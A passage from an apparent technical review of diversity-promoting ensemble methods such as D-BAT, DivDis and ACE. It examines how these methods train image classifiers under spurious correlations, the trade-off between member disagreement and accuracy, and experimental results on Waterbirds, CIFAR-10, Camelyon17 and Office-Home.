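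The proposition shows only that such ensembles exist, not that training produces them. It still undermines the argument that diverse members must cover the possible rules, at least for networks that can produce any labeling. For an ensemble to be useful, something besides the penalty must steer training toward good rules.

### Are trained members arbitrary?

Benoit and colleagues used an agreement score to test whether real members resemble arbitrary labelings. They trained two new networks on a member's labels, from different starting weights, and measured how often the two agreed on unseen inputs. The two should mostly agree if the labels follow a pattern that networks readily learn, whereas random labels contain no pattern to generalize.

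They applied this test to members trained from scratch on two tasks. One was the standard version of Waterbirds. The other divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, with source data constructed so that a rule networks learn easily matched every label. The table shows agreement scores and accuracy, which for Waterbirds is worst-group accuracy.

| Labels on new inputs | CIFAR-10 agreement | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Waterbirds agreement | Waterbirds accuracy |
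|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | 0.83 | 100% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Random | 0.63 | 50% | 0.55 | 50% |
| D-BAT | 0.82 | 60.1% | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| DivDis | 0.81 | 57.3% | 0.91 | 28.9% |

The members' agreement scores are close to those of the intended rule and far above those of random labels, so the members evidently follow some pattern, but their accuracy is poor. On these tasks, regular patterns that have little to do with the intended rule appear to be a bigger problem than arbitrary labels.

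The agreement score cannot identify those patterns, because a reversing member could also score highly. Two new networks could both learn to recognize the unlabeled set and reverse the first rule there.

### Requiring less disagreement

Daniels and colleagues call disagreement artificial when members disagree on inputs where the real rules agree. They designed ACE to avoid this by making members disagree only on the inputs where they already differ most. To find those inputs for two heads, they multiply the first head's probability for class 0 by the second head's probability for class 1, do the same with the classes swapped, and select the inputs with the highest products.

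The share of selected inputs rises steadily from zero to a bound the user sets, so the heads begin with only a few inputs and build on any existing differences from ordinary training. Because the heads train toward definite labels, their boundaries tend to move into gaps between groups of similar inputs. Daniels and colleagues assume that human concepts also divide the data along such gaps.

The correct pair of rules provably reaches the lowest possible loss if the bound is no higher than the share of inputs on which the rules really conflict. Such a bound removes D-BAT's preference for reversal over the intended rule, but other pairs can reach the same minimum. In one such pair, the second member reverses the first member's predictions on just enough recognizable inputs to meet the bound.

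The bound greatly affected ACE's accuracy in tests on six datasets with complete correlation. With a bound of 10%, ACE did better than D-BAT and DivDis when the rules conflicted on 10% of the unlabeled inputs, but its accuracy fell as conflicts became more common. With a bound of 50%, it did best when the rules conflicted on at least half of the inputs and poorly when they conflicted on fewer.

### Stopping before the wrong labels are learned

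Networks usually learn labels that fit a pattern before they memorize exceptions, so stopping training early could prevent some wrong answers. Țifrea and colleagues rely on this to detect inputs from unfamiliar classes. Their unlabeled set mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and they train each member in four steps:

1. Start with a classifier already trained on the source data.
2. Give every unlabeled input the same label, using a different label for each member.
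3. Continue training on the source data and these artificially labeled inputs together.
4. Keep the version of the network with the highest accuracy on held-out source data.

Suppose the artificial label is "camel" and the data include 100 labeled cows, 10 unlabeled cows and 10 unlabeled zebras. The unlabeled cows look like the labeled ones, so the network tends to call them "cow". It can learn to call them "camel" only by memorizing them, which takes longer. It learns to call the zebras "camel" quickly because no labeled examples contradict that answer. If training stops after the network has learned "camel" for the zebras but before it has memorized the unlabeled cows, the members agree on the cows and disagree on the zebras.

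Țifrea and colleagues prove that such a stopping point exists for a wide two-layer network trained by gradient descent. With high probability over the starting weights, the network then gives the correct label to every familiar input and the artificial label to every unfamiliar one. The number of steps is proportional to

$$\frac{\lVert C \rVert^2}{\lambda},$$

where $C$ is the matrix of cluster centers and $\lambda$ measures how well the network can separate them.

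The theorem assumes that the inputs form tight clusters of similar size and that clusters with different labels are far apart. It also limits the share of wrong labels within a cluster. For $q$ classes, the limit is at most $1/(4(q-1))$, or about 6% for five classes. In an experiment with five CIFAR-10 classes, about 11% of the images in each affected class had the wrong label. The method still worked, so the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary.

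The area under the ROC curve for detecting unfamiliar inputs was 0.89 when those inputs came from the other five CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary ensemble. On a medical imaging benchmark, the area averaged 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best rival method. Detection was harder when unfamiliar inputs closely resembled familiar ones, because the network learned the artificial label more slowly and training stopped before it had finished. On one collection of chest X-rays with unseen diseases, the area was only 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

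The defense is only partial for an ensemble that needs a second useful rule. It protects inputs that look like source data, but each member still learns the artificial label on unfamiliar inputs. In effect, Țifrea and colleagues deliberately train constant members. This suits their goal because they only need to flag a zebra, not classify it.

They note that the method works in practice when separating unfamiliar inputs from the source data is easier than memorizing wrong labels on familiar ones. This resembles the condition under which D-BAT fails. Early stopping keeps what a network learns first, which may exclude arbitrary labels. It does not prevent reversal if the network can recognize which dataset an input came from more easily than it can recognize the intended feature. Ginsberg and colleagues stop training when source accuracy drops, but this rule has the same weakness, because a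 reversing member can keep its source accuracy at 100%.

### Limiting the network's capacity

A less flexible model can produce fewer labelings. Suppose the four-quadrant task has 10 unlabeled points in the upper right and lower left quadrants. A flexible network can label them in 1,024 ways. A straight line through the origin that fits the source labels can produce at most 11 labelings, because it crosses the points one at a time as it turns from horizontal to vertical. So a few diverse lines can cover the possible rules when a few diverse networks cannot.

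The evidence for real networks is weaker. Pagliardini and colleagues report that their larger networks needed smaller diversity weights than the small LeNet networks they used on stacked images. They explain that a large network can overfit the unlabeled set and find ways to disagree without using new features. These are the weights they used for the larger networks:

| Dataset | Network | Diversity weight |
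|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five classes | ResNet-18 | 0.2 |
| Office-Home | ResNet-18 | 0.00001 |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 0.0001 |
| Camelyon17 | ResNet-50 | 0.000001 |

Capacity cannot be the only reason for the differences, since the two weights for ResNet-18 differ by a factor of 20,000. Pagliardini and colleagues also point to the unlabeled data. If the unlabeled data resemble the source data, the first member may be right on most examples, and a strong penalty then forces the second to be wrong. The researchers did not compare networks of different sizes on the same task.

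When Țifrea and colleagues replaced ResNet20 with the much larger WideResNet-28-10, the average area under the ROC curve for detecting unfamiliar inputs rose from 0.93 to 0.96. This fits the idea that larger networks recognize unfamiliar data more easily, although they did not test for reversal.

A simpler network does not ensure a better second rule either. Benoit and colleagues also trained a multilayer perceptron and a vision transformer on their CIFAR-10 task. D-BAT reached 56.1% with the perceptron and 59.2% with the transformer, compared with 60.1% with the ResNet. DivDis stayed between 57% and 59% with all three. A network with too little capacity may also be unable to learn the intended rule.

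### The effect of architecture and pretraining

Pretraining had a much larger effect. Benoit and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the standard version of Waterbirds, starting from either random weights or weights pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining raised worst-group accuracy from 25.3% to 59.1% for D-BAT and from 28.9% to 81.3% for DivDis. The agreement scores were high either way, so the members followed learnable patterns in both cases, but pretraining made the patterns more useful. ImageNet contains many kinds of birds, so the pretrained network probably represented features that distinguish them.

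In a larger comparison, they tested ten combinations of architecture and pretraining method on Office-Home and on the version of Waterbirds with complete correlation. The table shows six of them, with worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and average accuracy for Office-Home. All pretraining used ImageNet. "Supervised" means pretraining with its labels, while MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO are methods that don't use labels. ViT is a vision transformer.

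| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, D-BAT | Waterbirds, DivDis | Office-Home, ordinary | Office-Home, D-BAT | Office-Home, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 | 25.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
| ViT, MAE | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 |
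| ViT, DINO | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 |
| ViT, supervised | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 |

Using the second-best network instead of the best lowered scores by 10 to 21 points, depending on the method and dataset. The best network also differed between the two datasets. The supervised ViT was clearly ahead on Office-Home, but on Waterbirds, DivDis did worse with it than ordinary training did. ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor too, since the MAE network had the highest accuracy but was never the best choice.

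On Office-Home, much of the variation has little to do with diversity. With ordinary training, accuracy also dropped about 15 points from the best network to the second-best, and D-BAT changed most results by only a few points. Waterbirds is more informative, because the MAE and MoCo-v2 results there show that a good result from ordinary training does not predict a good second member. D-BAT raised accuracy from 11.9% to 55.5% with MAE, but by only half a point with MoCo-v2, which did much better under ordinary training.

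Adding members did not make up for a worse network. When Benoit and colleagues trained more D-BAT members with the supervised ViT on Waterbirds, the second member reached 57.1%, the third 45.0%, the fourth 45.5% and the fifth 44.5%. The later members still had to differ from the earlier ones, but none learned a better rule. Benoit and colleagues suggest, but did not test, giving the members different architectures and pretraining so that the ensemble does not depend on what one kind of network learns easily.

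## The trade-off between diversity and accuracy

When two members give different answers for the same input, at least one of them is wrong. Making members disagree on unlabeled inputs therefore means accepting some errors, but one member can make nearly all of them while the other stays accurate. This matters a great deal to a user who will keep only one member.

### A counting rule for two members

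Take any set of inputs with two classes. If two members disagree on an input, exactly one of them is wrong. If they agree, either both are right or both are wrong. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the members' error rates, $d$ their disagreement rate and $b$ the share of inputs on which both are wrong. Adding the error rates counts each disagreement once and each shared mistake twice, so

$$e_1 + e_2 = d + 2b.$$

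| Disagreement | Both wrong | First member's accuracy | Second member's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% | 90% | 60% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 18% | 1% | 90% | 90% |

If two members disagree on every input and one is 90% accurate, the other can be at most 10% accurate. If they disagree on half the inputs, one can be perfect while the other is right half the time. Two members that are each 90% accurate can disagree on at most 20% of the inputs, and they disagree on 18% if their errors are independent.

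Since $b$ cannot be negative, the second member's error rate is at least $d - e_1$. This limit also holds with more than two classes, where two members can disagree and both be wrong.

A second member that follows the intended rule makes no errors, so its disagreement rate with the first member equals the first member's error rate. The right amount of disagreement depends on that error rate, which helps explain why both output penalties are so sensitive to the spurious ratio. On Camelyon17, for example, an ordinary network classified 80.3% of the test hospital's images correctly. A partner that disagreed with it on every image would be right on 19.7%, and one that disagreed on half could be right on at most 69.7%. D-BAT's better member reached 93.1%. If the other member was about as accurate as the ordinary network, the two disagreed on no more than about 27% of the images, far from the total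 disagreement at which D-BAT's penalty is lowest.

### The ambiguity decomposition

People often justify diversity with a formula that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1995, the ambiguity decomposition. It applies to members that predict a number and to the squared error of their average. If $M$ members predict $f_1, \dots, f_M$, their average is $\bar f$ and the true value is $y$, then

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(f_i - y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(f_i - \bar f)^2.$$

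The first term on the right is the members' average squared error. The second is the ambiguity, which measures how widely the members' predictions spread around their average. The formula follows from writing each error $f_i - y$ as $(f_i - \bar f) + (\bar f - y)$, squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross terms cancel because the deviations from the average sum to zero.

The table gives some examples with a true value of 10.

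| Predictions | Average prediction | Members' average squared error | Ambiguity | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 11 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 and 14 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 6 and 16 | 11 | 26 | 25 | 1 |
| 8 and 20 | 14 | 52 | 36 | 16 |
| 10 and 20 | 15 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The formula subtracts the ambiguity, but changing the members' predictions to increase it can also change their average error. More diversity helps only when it raises the ambiguity by more than the average error. Moving the predictions from 8 and 14 to 6 and 16 raises both terms by 16, so the ensemble's error stays the same. Moving them from 8 and 14 to 8 and 20 quadruples the ambiguity, but the average error rises by more, and the ensemble gets much worse.

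The formula also concerns only the average. In the last row the average is off by 5, although one member is exactly right.

The counting rule is a special case of the formula. If the two classes are coded as 0 and 1 and each member predicts one of them, the members' average is 0.5 where they disagree, so the ambiguity and the squared error of the average are both 0.25. Where both members are wrong, the ambiguity is 0 and the squared error is 1. Averaged over all inputs, the formula becomes $b + d/4 = (e_1+e_2)/2 - d/4$, which rearranges to $e_1 + e_2 = d + 2b$.

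### Encouraging and discouraging diversity in 574 ensembles

Whether the exchange pays off for neural networks is an empirical question. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles to classify images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. Each ensemble had four members (three on ImageNet) with the same architecture, trained together. An extra term in the loss either rewarded or penalized differences between the members' predictions on the training images. They tried four measures of difference:

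- the variance of the probabilities that members give to the correct class;
- the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions, between each member's prediction and the average of the others;
- a version of the same divergence computed over all members at once;
- the Jensen gap, which is the members' average loss minus the loss of their averaged prediction, and which takes the place of the ambiguity when the loss is not squared error.

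They then compared each ensemble's accuracy with that of ordinary ensembles, counting a difference only if it exceeded two standard errors. The table shows how many ensembles had each result.

| Networks | Diversity | Worse | No clear change | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | encouraged | 12 | 7 | 66 |
| Large | encouraged | 82 | 38 | 14 |
| Small | discouraged | 46 | 33 | 3 |
| Large | discouraged | 40 | 78 | 37 |

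(The paper's text puts the share of small ensembles that improved with encouragement at 73%, while these counts give 78%.)

Encouraging diversity mostly helped the small networks, LeNet and an eight-layer ResNet. The exception was rewarding the divergence between each member and the rest, which hurt about as often as it helped. Among ensembles of large networks, such as ResNet-18 and WideResNet, encouraging diversity made 61% worse, and discouraging it was harmless or helpful in 74%. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18s reached 71.5% accuracy with ordinary training, 71.1% with moderate encouragement, 70.2% with strong encouragement and 71.4% with mild discouragement.

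Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to predictions that are already confident and correct, which make up most of a large network's output. Suppose two members both give the correct class a probability of 0.99, for an ensemble loss of 0.01. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the two can differ substantially only if one gives the correct class a lower probability. If one drops to 0.80, the average falls to 0.895 and the loss rises to 0.11. The constraint is much weaker when predictions are less confident. Two members at 0.5 can move to 0.3 and 0.7 without changing their average.

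A penalty that made members disagree only where they would otherwise be wrong would avoid this loss of accuracy. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images on which encouraging diversity had the largest effect. The same was true of small networks, although they make more of the uncertain predictions that can benefit from diversity.

Two further tests fit the explanation. When the researchers trained large networks with squared error, where one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, encouraging diversity improved 12 of 16 ensembles. When they trained with softened labels, which make networks less confident, encouraging diversity did less damage but still lowered accuracy. They have no firm explanation for why discouraging diversity is harmless. They suggest, but did not test, that it reduces random variation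 between networks, much as making the networks larger does.

Combining different architectures can also add diversity without reducing accuracy. Abe and colleagues formed over 1,000 ensembles from 304 separately trained networks. Among ensembles whose members were equally good, those with mixed architectures did slightly better. But choosing stronger members improved an ensemble far more than mixing architectures did, even though the strongest networks made nearly identical predictions. In contrast, among random forests, which average many decision trees, the most diverse forest performed best.

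### Averaging needs good members, choosing needs one

These results are strong evidence against diversity penalties for large networks whose predictions will be averaged on familiar kinds of images, but weaker evidence against D-BAT or DivDis. Abe and colleagues rewarded disagreement on labeled training images, where any disagreement means at least one member contradicts the known label, whereas D-BAT and DivDis reward it on unlabeled inputs. Their datasets also contained no planted spurious rule for a second member to avoid. Abe and colleagues themselves list D-BAT and DivDis among the methods that improved on ordinary ensembles by using extra data. They saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, but this is a mild distribution shift.

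The trade-off also depends on whether the user averages the members or keeps only one. Every bad member makes the average worse, but a user who keeps one member needs only that one to be good. With 50% disagreement, the counting rule allows two members to have accuracies of 50% and 100%, or 75% each. Both pairs have a mean accuracy of 75%, but the first is better for a user who keeps one member because it includes one that is 100% accurate.

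Pagliardini and colleagues report both uses for D-BAT with two members. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and source of unlabeled images | One ordinary network | Two ordinary networks, averaged | D-BAT, better member | D-BAT, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, test distribution | 86.0 | 85.8 | 88.7 | 87.5 |
| Camelyon17, test hospital | 80.3 | 80.9 | 93.1 | 91.9 |
| Camelyon17, different hospital | 80.3 | 80.9 | 88.8 | 85.9 |
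| Office-Home, test style | 50.4 | 52.0 | 51.1 | 52.7 |
| Office-Home, different style | 51.7 | 53.9 | 51.7 | 54.5 |

On Waterbirds and Camelyon17, keeping the better ensemble member was 1 to 3 points more accurate than averaging. On Office-Home, averaging was better by a similar margin, and it helped ordinary networks almost as much as those trained with D-BAT. We would expect this if D-BAT found a better rule on the first two datasets but only produced networks that made slightly different mistakes on the third.

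The argument for choosing has a weak point, which is that the user must be able to find the good member. Lee and colleagues derive a number of randomly chosen labels that is enough to pick the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$m = \frac{2\,(\log 2N - \log \delta)}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the second best. For two heads, a gap of 20 percentage points and a 95% chance of success, the formula gives 220 labels. For 64 heads it gives 393, so extra heads add fairly little to the cost. The gap matters much more, since halving it quadruples the number of labels, although a mistake between two nearly equal heads also does little harm. These are worst-case figures. In their experiments, labeling the 16 inputs with the most disagreement was enough to choose between two heads.

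A bad member must also not make the good one worse. D-BAT guarantees this for its first member, which trains alone, so a user who chooses the right member never does worse than with an ordinary network. DivDis doesn't guarantee this because its heads train together on a shared feature extractor. That may be why it did worse than an ordinary network when the label was wavy hair.

### Setting the diversity weight

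The diversity weight controls how much accuracy training gives up for disagreement. Its best value varies widely, and Pagliardini and colleagues used weights from 1 down to 0.000001. They point to two reasons, network size and unlabeled data that resemble the source data. The counting rule makes the second reason precise, because it limits how much two accurate members can disagree.

The way they chose the weight probably also favored small values. On Waterbirds, Office-Home and Camelyon17, they tried powers of ten and kept the setting with the highest validation accuracy averaged over both members. With two classes, that average cannot exceed $1 - d/2$. A weight that produced one perfect member and one at 50% would average 75% and rank below a weight that produced two members at 80%. This criterion is sensible for an ensemble whose predictions will be averaged, but it can reject the best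 setting for a user who will keep only one member. It also requires labels from outside the source distribution.

On Camelyon17, the chosen weight of 0.000001 was the smallest tested, so an even smaller one might have done as well. It is hard to see how a penalty this weak could raise accuracy by 13 points. The gradients of D-BAT's two-class penalty and the ordinary classification loss with respect to a logit never exceed 1 in magnitude. At this weight, the gradient from an unlabeled image is therefore at most a millionth the size of that from a badly misclassified labeled image. With unlimited training, even a tiny weight could decide predictions that the labels leave open, but training lasted 60 epochs. The gain may also have come from ResNet-50's normalization layers, which could have adapted to the new hospital's images as those images passed through the network. Training with the same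 unlabeled images and a weight of zero would separate this effect from that of disagreement.

DivDis uses much larger weights on its mutual information penalty than D-BAT uses on its own penalty, mostly 10 but up to 1,000. The weights aren't directly comparable, because mutual information between two-class predictions never exceeds 0.69, while D-BAT's penalty has no upper limit. A large weight is also safer for DivDis when the rules conflict on half of the unlabeled inputs, because the intended rule already has the lowest possible penalty in that case.

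Lee and colleagues claim that held-out source accuracy is enough to tune DivDis. They base this on 16 combinations of the diversity weight and the weight on class frequencies, tested on the standard version of Waterbirds. A similar grid on CelebA gave the same pattern. They also tuned DivDis on Waterbirds for average accuracy on shifted data, without labels showing which group each image belonged to. Worst-group accuracy was 81.0%, compared with 85.6% when they tuned for the worst group directly. For another method, which retrains on a first model's errors, it dropped from 86.7% to 62.5% without the labels. On CelebA, DivDis scored 55.0% either way, while the other method dropped from 81.1% to 40.6%. DivDis is easier to tune without group labels, but on CelebA a user who has those labels would do much better with the other method.

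The claim does not extend to complete correlation, where Daniels and colleagues found that source loss and test error were unrelated. In that case, held-out source data can be used to detect a weight so high that it overrides the labels, but not one that is too low.

### How many members to train

Benoit and colleagues found no benefit from increasing the ensemble from two members to five, although a larger ensemble should be more likely to include a member that follows the intended rule. On Waterbirds with complete correlation, D-BAT's best member stayed at 57.1%, so none of the added members beat the better of the first two. On Office-Home, going from three members to five left D-BAT at 62.6% and lowered DivDis from 54.6% to 53.1%. D-BAT freezes earlier members, so its best result cannot fall as more are added. DivDis retrains every head each time, so its best result can fall, as it did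 with 64 heads.

Part of the reason may be that, with only two classes, a third member cannot disagree with both of the first two when they predict different classes. Suppose D-BAT's first two members give class 1 probabilities of 90% and 10% on an input. The third member's average penalty is 0.69 if it gives class 1 a probability of 50%, and 0.96 if it matches either of the first two. Training therefore pushes the third member toward 50% where the first two disagree, and toward the opposite class where they agree. If one of the first two already follows the intended rule, they agree only where both are right, so predicting the opposite class there is always a mistake.

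Minimizing mutual information has a similar consequence. If one DivDis head follows the intended rule and predicts both classes equally often, any head that is independent of it is right on half of the inputs. With 64 independent heads, the other 63 would all have chance accuracy, but the shared feature extractor would still have to support them. These inaccurate heads would do no harm if the heads were separate networks and the user could identify the accurate one.

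More members help when there are more rules to find, as on the four-block images, where Lee and colleagues call the correct number of heads crucial. More members can also improve the ensemble's averaged prediction. Pagliardini and colleagues found that D-BAT ensembles of up to five members did better than ordinary ensembles of the same size on Waterbirds and Office-Home. This doesn't contradict the finding of Benoit and colleagues, who measured the best single member.

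Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) varied the diversity weight and the number of heads together in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*. They attached several heads to a frozen spiking network, whose units communicate by brief pulses. They trained the heads to classify clear satellite images correctly and to disagree on blurred copies, with disagreement measured by a Jensen–Shannon divergence. They chose blurring because independently trained networks already disagreed about ten times as much on blurred images as on clear ones, so this comes close to adding diversity only where the members would be unsure anyway.

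They then averaged the heads and tested whether low confidence could identify images from an unfamiliar dataset. The table shows part of their sweep. Each entry is the percentage of unfamiliar images that the ensemble misclassified as familiar, at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, so lower is better.

| Diversity weight | 2 heads | 3 heads | 5 heads | 7 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
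| 0.1 | 39.3 | 39.6 | 37.9 | 38.0 |
| 0.3 | 40.5 | 38.8 | 38.0 | 39.2 |
| 0.5 | 39.2 | 38.8 | 36.9 | 37.6 |

The full sweep covered five weights and two to seven heads, and all results were between 36.9% and 40.5%. Results for a single setting typically varied by 3 to 6 points between the three networks tested, so neither the weight nor the number of heads made a clear difference. Five heads looked slightly better than two, and seven brought no further gain.

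The disagreement penalty barely reduced accuracy on clear images. With three networks of five heads each, accuracy was 98.5% with and without the penalty for one architecture, and 98.3% compared with 98.4% for another. Freezing the network probably helped, because the penalty could not alter the features that the heads relied on. Anumasa and colleagues also varied the penalty's weight only fivefold, compared with a millionfold range for D-BAT, and measured how well the averaged heads detected unfamiliar images. Detection changed little across that range, but the weight may matter more when one head has to recover the intended rule.
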